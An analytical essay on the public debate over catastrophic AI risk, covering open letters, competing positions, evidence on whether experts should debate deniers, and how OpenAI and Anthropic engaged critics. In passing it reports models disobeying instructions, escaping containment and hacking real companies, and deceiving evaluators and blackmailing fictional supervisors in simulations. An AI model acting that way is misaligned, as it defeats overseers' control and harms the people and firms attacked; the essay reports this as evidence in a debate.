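# Public debate about AI risk: why developers join or avoid it, and what it does to public opinion

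## What is disputed about AI risk, and who argues about it in public

The public debate about AI risk concerns whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, and what the companies that build it should do about that risk. Researchers argued about this among themselves for years. The debate spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the heads of several AI companies signed a warning about human extinction. In September 2026, after new warnings from inside the industry, PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) described continuing disagreement over whether such systems could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, and whether the companies are doing enough to prevent it.

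A developer, in what follows, is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### What the terms mean

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A catastrophe can happen without being existential. For example, a group that used an AI model to design a pathogen might kill millions of people and still leave humanity in control of its future. Speakers often switch between the two meanings of risk within a single answer.

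P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because each speaker chooses the outcome and the period. Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a collection of statements by developers' leaders about extreme risk, quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, as saying in 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher in one survey sees "something like a 10%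 chance" that the technology kills everyone if people keep building it. Although the percentages are similar, Hubinger's covers a decade, Musk's has neither a set period nor a definite outcome, and the one Scher cited assumes that people keep building AI.

Experts disagree about the size of AI risk even when they are given the same definition of it. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%. Others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give an estimate because they thought too little is known.

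People inside and outside AI labs also interpret risk estimates differently. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about something without precedent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People outside may take the number literally, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

### The claims in dispute

Behind the probabilities lie three factual disagreements, and someone can accept one claim while rejecting the others.

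People disagree about how soon very capable AI systems will arrive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that what he calls "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) was a handful of years away. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cited some evidence that progress had slowed. But by September 2026 Axios was describing large leaps in models' autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research, so the argument that progress has slowed is now weak.

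A model's test scores are separate from its effects on the world. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with people on the other side of the debate, the forecasters behind a scenario of very fast progress. They agreed that existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028, but that AI would keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. That forecast covers the period before any "strong" AGI, and they disagree about whether such a system will emerge.

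One dispute is whether people can keep such systems under control. Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. Control, in the technical sense, means monitoring and restrictions that hold even when a system pursues something else. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", think control without alignment can be enough; AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Models have disobeyed instructions during testing, and in some cases have broken out of containment and hacked real companies, as TVW noted. In simulations, they have tried to deceive evaluators and blackmail fictional supervisors. The break-ins are stronger evidence than the simulations because the victims were real. They show that present restrictions can fail against present models, but they don't settle how a system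 far more capable than its overseers would behave, or whether better restrictions would hold it.

The last disagreement is about whether firms and states would stop in time. A developer that halts alone loses its position to a rival, so every developer could prefer a general halt and still carry on. States face the same problem. In Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, describes two struggles for dominance, one between the United States and China and the other between companies, and he wants development of the most advanced systems to slow. President Trump has stressed winning the race with China. He has signed orders to limit state regulation, and he prefers a voluntary arrangement in which developers let intelligence agencies screen models before release.

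### The open letters

Three open letters turned these disagreements into a public argument. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March 2023, and the press picked it up a week later. Its signatories called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI research in general and the use of products already on the market could continue, though people often misremember the letter as a call to stop AI altogether.

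Fortune (2023) highlighted Musk and the heads of two smaller AI firms, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, among the first 1,100 or so signatories. Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not sign. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

All three of the absent chief executives signed the next statement. The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement was a single sentence calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no proposal for reducing that risk. The Center wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry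 Leaders Warn*. They included other founders or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two researchers who later co-founded xAI. The Future of Life Institute lists no one from Meta's leadership as a signatory.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a rebuttal, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, the same day. They accepted that the chance of a rogue system might have risen but denied that this risk should be the top priority. Their reasons are still the clearest statement of one of the main positions in the debate.

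The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, went much further. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the organisers define as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, and even its supporters describe it differently. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

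The signatories of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement ranged from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Few leaders of AI developers signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It counted no one from Meta or xAI, though the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, mentions researchers from Meta. The only chief executive of a large developer to sign was Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai.

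In July 2026, AI company leaders signed another, milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

Leaders of the big Western developers have signed texts that name a danger or prepare an option, but not texts that call for a halt to their own work. Rivalry between firms explains only part of this, because the 2023 pause and the 2025 prohibition would have bound every developer at once. Leaders might still have thought either demand unworkable or too blunt, though critics have a less generous explanation for why they didn't sign.

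### Four positions

Scher argues that the risk is large and near. The reasoning is roughly that developers openly aim to build systems far smarter than any person, and that they train these systems rather than designing them part by part, so nobody can fully understand or predict what comes out. On this view, the maker of an ordinary product can find a fault and fix it, but developers whose system can outmanoeuvre them may be unable to fix anything after the first serious fault. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected gradual progress that people could make safe. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind is more informative than a campaigner repeating a long-held view, though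 it is still one person's judgement. Scher's argument depends on its first step, that such systems can be built soon.

Yann LeCun denies that step. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he dismissed talk of existential risk as "complete B.S." and said that people should first have "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". The serious argument behind the joke is that engineers make machines safe by studying particular designs and how they fail. If current methods do not lead to superintelligence, nobody has the design yet, and today's safety proposals are guesses about an unknown machine. AI has improved so much since 2024 that the house cat is now a poor comparison. But current methods may still level off below the capability that worries Scher, and LeCun's critics can't prove that they won't. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, even without such a limit, very capable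 AI will spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

Lazar and colleagues are less concerned with when the danger might arrive than with the problems that talk about it displaces. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, but earlier and more easily. In their view, if the signatories of the May 2023 statement believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. If they believe the danger is some way off, they should put inequality, surveillance and the abuse of power first, because the institutions built to handle those problems will also handle the rest.

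The argument is strong, but it overlooks that a danger ten years away can need ten years of preparation. Its second half is also dated, because Hubinger and Christiano now speak of a decade or less. They therefore face the first half, to which the usual reply is that a rival would carry on. Present harms and catastrophe are also harder to separate than either camp tends to suggest. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, formerly a safety specialist at OpenAI, complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Her own concern is that unreliable models used to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, which would not require superintelligence. Researchers have begun to test whether talk of extinction crowds out attention to other harms.

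The remaining position is about the motives behind warnings of AI risk. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic argued in 2023 that "AI doomerism is a decoy". Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, quoted him with approval in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). Ng argued that far-fetched scenarios take regulators' time away from privacy, transparency and competition law, which would cost technology companies money. He also said he could not see how AI would lead to extinction, and promised to ask people who could. Lazar and colleagues add the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that the rules developers propose would entrench those same developers. The argument does not require anyone to be lying, because a sincere warning can also serve a company's interests.

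The view that AI companies warn of extinction simply because it is good business has trouble explaining why the companies differ. One would expect the leaders of Meta and Google to issue such warnings too, but Mark Zuckerberg has treated deception by AI systems as a longer-term, theoretical risk, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk could be missing out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023 but told Congress in 2025 that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous".

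These positions overlap. LeCun thinks an AI takeover is far-fetched, but he also told TVW that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. That is close to Lazar's view on power, though the two differ greatly in tone. A person can also believe both that the risk is real and that developers profit from saying so.

### Who takes part, and how

Developers speak mostly through their chief executives, who disagree with each other nearly as much as with their critics. Their employees also speak publicly, sometimes as they leave. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Academics are on every side. Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction, while Narayanan and Ng have publicly doubted that it should be the top priority. The campaigners include MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which write most of the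 open letters. Officials decide whether any proposals become law. Journalists report on the debate and occasionally join it. Franzen, who covers AI for VentureBeat, wrote that he worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

The public argument takes several forms. An open letter shows how many people, and which ones, will endorse a single text. A long essay lets an executive set out a theory of the danger without interruption, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) counted three in two weeks of July 2026, from Hassabis, Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. When someone testifies, legislators can press for an answer. Interviews and podcasts reach far more people, but the host may not know enough to object. On social media, news of a resignation or a probability estimate can spread worldwide in a day without its qualifications.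 Opponents sometimes write to each other at length, or together, as Kapoor and his rivals did. In a formal debate, two sides argue for and against a motion, usually before an audience that votes, and neither side controls what the other will ask.

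## Whether to accept a public debate

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe still disagree about whether to debate it in public. In the first half of 2023, Conjecture, a London company that works on AI safety, made a standing offer to debate AI risk with anyone who wrote in with a topic. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied on the same web page that this was the wrong way to argue about the subject. Neither side cited evidence, but psychologists have tested related questions on vaccines, climate change and economics.

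### The offer and the reply

Conjecture preferred live discussions, streamed on YouTube or Twitch. It gave priority to people with more reach and promised to explain any refusal. Its suggested topics included whether extinction is the default outcome of building powerful AI, how hard such systems will be to control, and whether a global moratorium on superintelligence is feasible. It gave two debates as examples. In one, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and the software investor Joseph Jacks debated whether AGI is an existential risk. In the other, the economist Robin Hanson and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn debated pausing AI research.

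Conjecture argued that debate spreads truth because it tests ideas and filters out weaker arguments. It also argued that people who debate in public have to stay consistent over time or adjust their beliefs when new evidence arrives.

Hubinger called the claim about truth "extremely not true". In his view many things sound good in a debate and break down under careful analysis, and the pressure to look good in front of an audience works against finding out what is true. He proposed four alternatives:

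- private discussions between experts, with a public summary afterwards
- adversarial collaborations (studies that opponents design and carry out together), with a public write-up
- public talks where the audience can ask about whatever confuses it
- panels of experts who hold different opinions

He did not answer the point about consistency. I think it is the better of Conjecture's two arguments, but it supports public statements in general more than it supports debates. Sam Altman's reversal on federal licensing, for example, is on record because he testified to Congress twice. A debate adds an opponent who can ask about the change on the spot.

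Hubinger and Conjecture agreed that the risk is serious but disagreed about the format. Hubinger works for a developer, Anthropic, which gives him an obvious reason to prefer private discussions, where the participants decide what becomes public. But he says that his comments are his own and not Anthropic's, and he has publicly given a high estimate of the extinction risk, so he was hardly trying to hide the danger.

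Conjecture had already tried something close to his first alternative. At the end of 2022 it hosted discussions between its staff and outside researchers to bring out their disagreements and find the cruxes, the beliefs that would change someone's conclusion if they changed. Miotti (2023), in *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, called this a minimum first step towards coordination, since people cannot coordinate without knowing each other's positions. In one discussion, on 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano and Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour argued in writing on Slack, and Conjecture later published a summary with a lightly edited transcript. Another paired Leahy with Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

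Conjecture said it was moving to open debates because its earlier discussions had been quite technical exchanges between specialists, while AI risk was becoming a mainstream subject. That is a reasonable answer to part of Hubinger's complaint. Two specialists writing to each other can find exactly where they disagree, but few voters will read the transcript. Hubinger's talks and panels would reach more people, though a panel can also create the pressure to perform that he objects to. *Debate experiments at The Curve, LessOnline and Manifest*, an organiser's account, reports some success with a panel that took questions from a single, respected person. The organiser thought that speakers in ordinary debates are so afraid of losing that they end up discussing things that interest nobody. This is one person's impression of a few events, but it is consistent with Hubinger's worry.

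In June 2023 Conjecture told a group of critics that its debate offer still stood. It does not appear to have announced an end to the offer since, or to have published how many debates resulted. Leahy, its most visible debater, ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

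### What happens when the expert stays away

Scientists who study vaccines or the climate have faced this choice for much longer, because people who deny well-established findings often challenge them to debate. Some worry that taking part gives the denier a platform, or that correcting the audience's mistaken belief will strengthen it.

Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, considered how a host should weight the two sides of such a discussion. In 2019 two of those three psychologists had published work on the speaker's side of the problem. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States, five on vaccination and one on climate change. Participants first stated their attitude to getting vaccinated, or to acting against climate change, and whether they intended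 to do it. They then heard or read an interview with a science denier. Chance decided what came next:

- no advocate for science appeared
- an advocate answered with facts about the topic, for example the vaccine's safety record
- an advocate exposed the denier's technique, for example by pointing out that nobody can promise 100% safety for any medical product, so a demand for it is an impossible expectation
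- an advocate did both

Participants then answered the same questions again. The table gives the average benefit of each response in standard deviations, so that results from different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate present rather than absent | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Facts rather than no facts | 0.21 | 0.33 |
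| Exposing the technique rather than not | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both together rather than one alone | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered him. Either kind of answer reduced the damage, and the small advantage of combining them could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that answering him backfired, even among people with little confidence in vaccines or among American conservatives. When the denier went unanswered, those groups' views shifted the most, and either rebuttal reduced the damage more among conservatives than among liberals. But the researchers had not planned their samples around these comparisons, and they treat them as only suggestive.

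In five of the six experiments, however, the discussion left people, on the whole, less favourable to the scientific position than before, even though many had heard an advocate for it. This counts against Conjecture's idea that debate filters out weak arguments, since a weak argument kept some of its force after a competent reply. It also counts against taking Hubinger's reply as a reason to refuse every debate, because staying away had the worst result. The researchers allowed one exception: refusing is better than any rebuttal if it causes the host to cancel, because the audience then never hears the denier.

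The experiments have limits that matter to a speaker. The advocate's lines were scripted, whereas a real guest may be nervous or badly prepared. The experiments measured opinions straight after the discussion, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. They also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

### What a one-against-one format suggests about experts

Even a good performance can mislead an audience about where experts stand. If nearly all experts agree, a debate with one from each side suggests an even split, a problem known as false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether telling people how many experts were on each side would correct that impression.

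In one of his experiments, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that raising the minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find a job, and 36% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

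The pair of comments made people see less agreement on the near-unanimous statements, even though the exact figures were on the same screen. The comments hardly changed how much agreement people saw on the divided statements. People who read the comments also distinguished less between the two kinds of statement when they judged whether experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

The effects were modest. In three related experiments, people judged films from critics' reviews, and the effect was largest when Koehler made them rate each excerpt, and so pay attention to it. He makes the plausible guess that a video of two experts debating might distort perceptions more than two written comments did.

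A host can reduce the problem. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes a later experiment in which people gave climate change deniers less weight after reading a statement that stressed the broad consensus among experts. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement won't remove the distortion completely. Schmid and colleagues discuss a different remedy, inviting more people from the side with more evidence.

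### Why AI risk is a different case

These experiments apply imperfectly to debates about AI, because experts largely agree about vaccines and climate change but disagree about AI risk, as Svenska Dagbladet's survey showed. So neither side in such a debate can claim to defend science against deniers.

In the vaccine experiments, a good result meant that the audience stayed close to the scientific consensus. There is no comparable standard for p(doom). If an audience moves towards Yann LeCun's view after hearing him unopposed, whether people call that damage or progress will depend on whether they share Hubinger's view or LeCun's. The finding that an unopposed speaker moves people probably does apply to AI debates, and it applies equally to a speaker who warns of extinction.

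False balance is a smaller danger in debates about AI risk than in debates about vaccines. AI risk resembles the statements in Koehler's study on which experts were divided, where opposing comments did little harm. Two informed people who disagree about extinction give the audience a roughly fair picture, though the audience may not hear about researchers with views in between or those who decline to give a number. But the evidence on narrower claims can be one-sided. For example, a programme would create false balance if it had guests debate whether AI models have hacked real companies, as if that were an open question. A speaker should therefore check the exact motion as well as the general topic.

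Exposing the opponent's technique is also riskier in debates about AI. It worked against a man who was in fact using a trick, but critics who call every warning a cover for regulatory capture, and developers who call every sceptic a denier, use the same kind of rebuttal without showing that it applies to their opponent. I would answer the argument first and bring up technique only when the audience can see it for themselves.

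### Questions for an invited speaker

A speaker who mainly wants to find out who is right should choose a slower format, as Hubinger advises. For someone who wants to inform an audience, the evidence suggests five questions. I put the audience first because it determines whether the debate matters, and the speaker's reputation last because fear of looking weak can lead people to accept debates they should decline.

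1. Who will hear it? A live stream for people who already follow AI closely may reach few who are undecided, while a television audience may be hearing the arguments for the first time. Hostility is a poor reason to refuse. In the vaccine experiments the audiences that seemed hardest to persuade were no worse for hearing an answer, and some of them gained the most.

2. Will those people hear the other side anyway? The speaker should ask the host what happens after a refusal. If the opponent will appear alone, the finding about absence applies with full force. If another guest can make the case as well or better, it hardly applies. A challenge like Conjecture's produces no debate at all unless somebody accepts it, so refusing one leaves no empty chair, although the challenger may still make the same case in interviews.

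3. Does the opponent hold a position that informed people hold? A speaker can check this by looking for researchers with relevant knowledge who have defended it in print. LeCun's doubts about superintelligence pass easily, and so does Hubinger's fear of extinction. If the position fails, the speaker can ask the host to state at the start where experts stand, or to change the balance of guests. If the host refuses but will broadcast anyway, it may still be better to go.

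4. May the speaker answer freely? Contracts, an employer's rules and the law on share offerings can all restrict what someone at a developer may say. A practical test is to write down the hardest questions the opponent could fairly ask and mark the ones that are off limits. The experiments compared an advocate who answers with one who is absent. Nobody tested one who turns up and declines to answer, and I suspect that many viewers would take it as an admission.

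5. What will people take a refusal to mean? Silence lets the opponent supply the reason. Conjecture's promise to explain its refusals is a good rule for the other side too, and an explanation is more convincing when it comes with another format and a date. The speaker's record also matters. A chief executive who regularly answers well-informed critics can turn down one challenge without looking evasive, but one who turns down all of them cannot.

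### Two invitations

Suppose a public broadcaster invites a safety researcher at an AI developer to debate on evening television whether AI could cause human extinction. Her opponent would be a professor who thinks current methods will never lead to superintelligence. The audience is large and mostly undecided. The producer says the professor will get the time to himself if she declines. Plenty of informed people share the professor's view, so debating him won't lend respectability to a fringe claim. Her employer lets her speak for herself on everything except unreleased models, and she can say so at the start. Viewers would probably take a refusal to mean the company had something to hide.

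She should accept, but she should not expect to win over the audience, since even the successful rebuttals in the vaccine experiments mostly limited the other speaker's effect. If her employer also forbade her to talk about containment failures, she could not answer the professor's most natural question, and it would be better to decline and suggest an independent researcher who could.

Suppose a podcaster challenges a developer's chief executive to a live-streamed debate a few weeks before the company sells shares to the public. The podcaster claims that AI companies staged the break-ins by their own models for publicity. He offers no evidence, and no researcher on any side of the argument agrees with him. He has many subscribers, but he says there will be no show unless the chief executive comes. The company's lawyers have told the chief executive not to discuss future products or business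 risks beyond what is in the share documents, which rules out most of what a listener would want to know.

He should decline because the debate would give a baseless claim equal standing, he could not answer it properly, and the event will not happen without him. Some listeners will still call him a coward. He can limit that by publishing his reasons and whatever records of the break-ins he is free to release, and by naming a date after the share sale when he will take questions in public.

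If the podcaster goes ahead without the chief executive, the chief executive's legal position stays the same, but being absent does more harm. The company should then ask whether an outside investigator who has examined the break-ins would appear, without telling that person what to say. If the challenger were an informed critic such as Heidy Khlaaf, only the legal obstacle would remain. That would justify a delay of some weeks, and the chief executive should agree to the debate before the delay begins.

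## How developers handled public disagreement up to August 2026

Developers have mostly dealt with their critics outside formal debates. Since 2015 their leaders have written long essays, given interviews, signed joint statements, published technical reports, occasionally replied to a named person, consulted the public, or said nothing. Most of these methods do not let a critic answer in front of the same audience, and only some commit the developer to anything outsiders can check later.

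### The methods

A developer who publishes a long essay gives critics almost no space in it. OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023. Sam Altman had sent a draft to Nate Soares of MIRI, who later posted his comments. Soares thought Altman had cut or loosened some sentences to make room for other views, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his position on the important disagreements. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want later, when climate change starts to be a real threat. Neither response appeared on OpenAI's page.

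Many promises in developers' essays are vague. OpenAI wrote that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems and that it would give more detail later in the year, but it didn't name an auditor or a standard.

How much criticism a developer faces in an interview depends on the host. In July 2023, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Dario Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well but put the chance that they would go wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", without defining "wrong" (Fortune, 2023). In late 2024, a Fox News interviewer asked Altman what would happen if the tool decided to take over. Altman answered that tools are already smarter than people in many senses, and gave the internet as an example. A well-informed opponent would have replied that the question was about a tool with goals of its own, which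 the internet doesn't have. Ross Douthat opened his 2026 interview with Amodei by discussing two of Amodei's essays, according to Sozai's transcript, *Anthropic's CEO*. That approach can lead to a deep conversation, but it starts from the guest's account of the problem.

Signing a joint statement takes less effort and reveals less. Coverage of the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 led with Altman's name, as in Bove (2023), *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*. The statement had no place for a reply, and signing it committed no one to any action. Critics have still found it useful because they can quote it when a signatory later plays down the danger.

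Technical safety reports give critics the most material to examine. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and test results, for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models, from May 2025, is well over 100 pages long. Amodei later cited four of those pages as evidence that models can develop obsessions. Outside researchers can repeat some of the tests on a released model and publish objections to the developer's interpretation. But the developer chooses the tests, and outsiders cannot repeat them on a version it never released. A system card also describes past behaviour and does not commit the company to future decisions.

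Chief executives rarely reply to critics by name, but Amodei did in January 2026. He attacked the view that an AI system can't go rogue any more than a robot vacuum cleaner can, and added in a footnote that this was not a straw man because he understood Yann LeCun to hold it. He did not quote LeCun, who had no chance to reply in the same text, but naming him lets readers look up what LeCun has said.

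Consultation gives outsiders a formal say. In February 2023, OpenAI called for "public consultation for major decisions", and in May it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic input. That October, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft rules for a model. Both exercises concerned how an AI model should behave, not whether the company should build more powerful models or how fast, so they gave people who feared a catastrophe no way to vote on those decisions.

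Silence is hard to notice without an earlier statement to compare it with. Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to the labour market. That would be unremarkable from most chief executives, but Altman had written very differently in 2015.

### OpenAI

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a system could wipe people out without malice, because it might use up resources they depend on while pursuing some ordinary goal. He compared this to the way we kill bacteria without ill will when we wash our hands. He did not know whether such a system was ten or a hundred years away, but he called it "sloppy, dangerous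 thinking" to dismiss the danger because it was distant.

Readers could respond on the same page, but the 174 responses in an archived copy are all upvotes.

In June 2015, Sam Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". People still quote the line as proof of cynicism. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, also recorded him saying that if he were president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety. He would have had little reason to add that if he only wanted to promote AI companies.

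OpenAI's posts were just as direct in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company said it would operate "as if these risks are existential". In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. They wanted smaller models exempt from such rules, and rejected stopping development altogether because that would require something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then.

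OpenAI made the most specific promise on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). It said that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to control it. It set up a team to solve the problem within four years and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort. In a footnote, it added that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community, which gave its critics a role that few developers have ever given theirs.

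The pledge specified a share of computing power and a deadline, but only OpenAI could measure how much the team received, so the public had to rely on leaks to find out what had happened. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

Altman's tone had already changed. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". "The Intelligence Age" followed in 2024, and by 2025 he had turned against federal licensing. OpenAI continued to discuss AI risk. In a November 2025 post, according to Rediff (2025), the company stressed safety and alignment research as a guide to global decisions. But it was most concrete about economic downsides, namely a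 difficult transition and perhaps a change in the "fundamental socioeconomic contract".

Altman may simply have become less worried as he saw how the models behaved. If so, he has never said which part of his 2015 argument he now thinks is wrong, and he can write essays and give friendly interviews without having to.

### Anthropic

Anthropic said little at first, and its motto was "show, don't tell". *Core views on AI safety*, which it published on 8 March 2023, explained this motto and described three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing safety methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and developers must not build it. Anthropic said that in the pessimistic case its job would be to collect the evidence and "sound the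 alarm".

Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety* did not specify what evidence would show that we live in its pessimistic scenario. One outside reader sent Anthropic's leaders this question, among others, and remarked that the company had publicly engaged with such questions less than OpenAI or DeepMind's alignment team had. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak complained that the essay never discussed incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up. That is a serious gap, because Anthropic's case for building dangerous models rests on its being more careful than its rivals.

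Anthropic made one promise that outsiders could check. It said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023. But the company can rewrite the policy, and did so in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Amodei has defended flexibility in general terms, saying that lines that seem important in advance often look silly in retrospect. Critics can reply that a commitment matters most when keeping it is inconvenient. They could at least see that this commitment had changed, because Anthropic had put it in writing.

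Private assurances are harder to judge. In *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capability. The company later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing that frontier. The 2023 essay supports only part of the complaint. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities and had held back its first Claude model, but it did not promise to stay behind its rivals.

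Amodei's own writing has moved back and forth between hope and warning. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on how much good AI could do, partly in answer to his reputation as a "doomer". He opened it by saying that he thinks and talks a lot about the risks, according to the copy kept by Longterm Wiki. He later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Anthropic had a duty to warn the world, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said he felt obliged to talk about what could go wrong because the world could be so good if everything went right.

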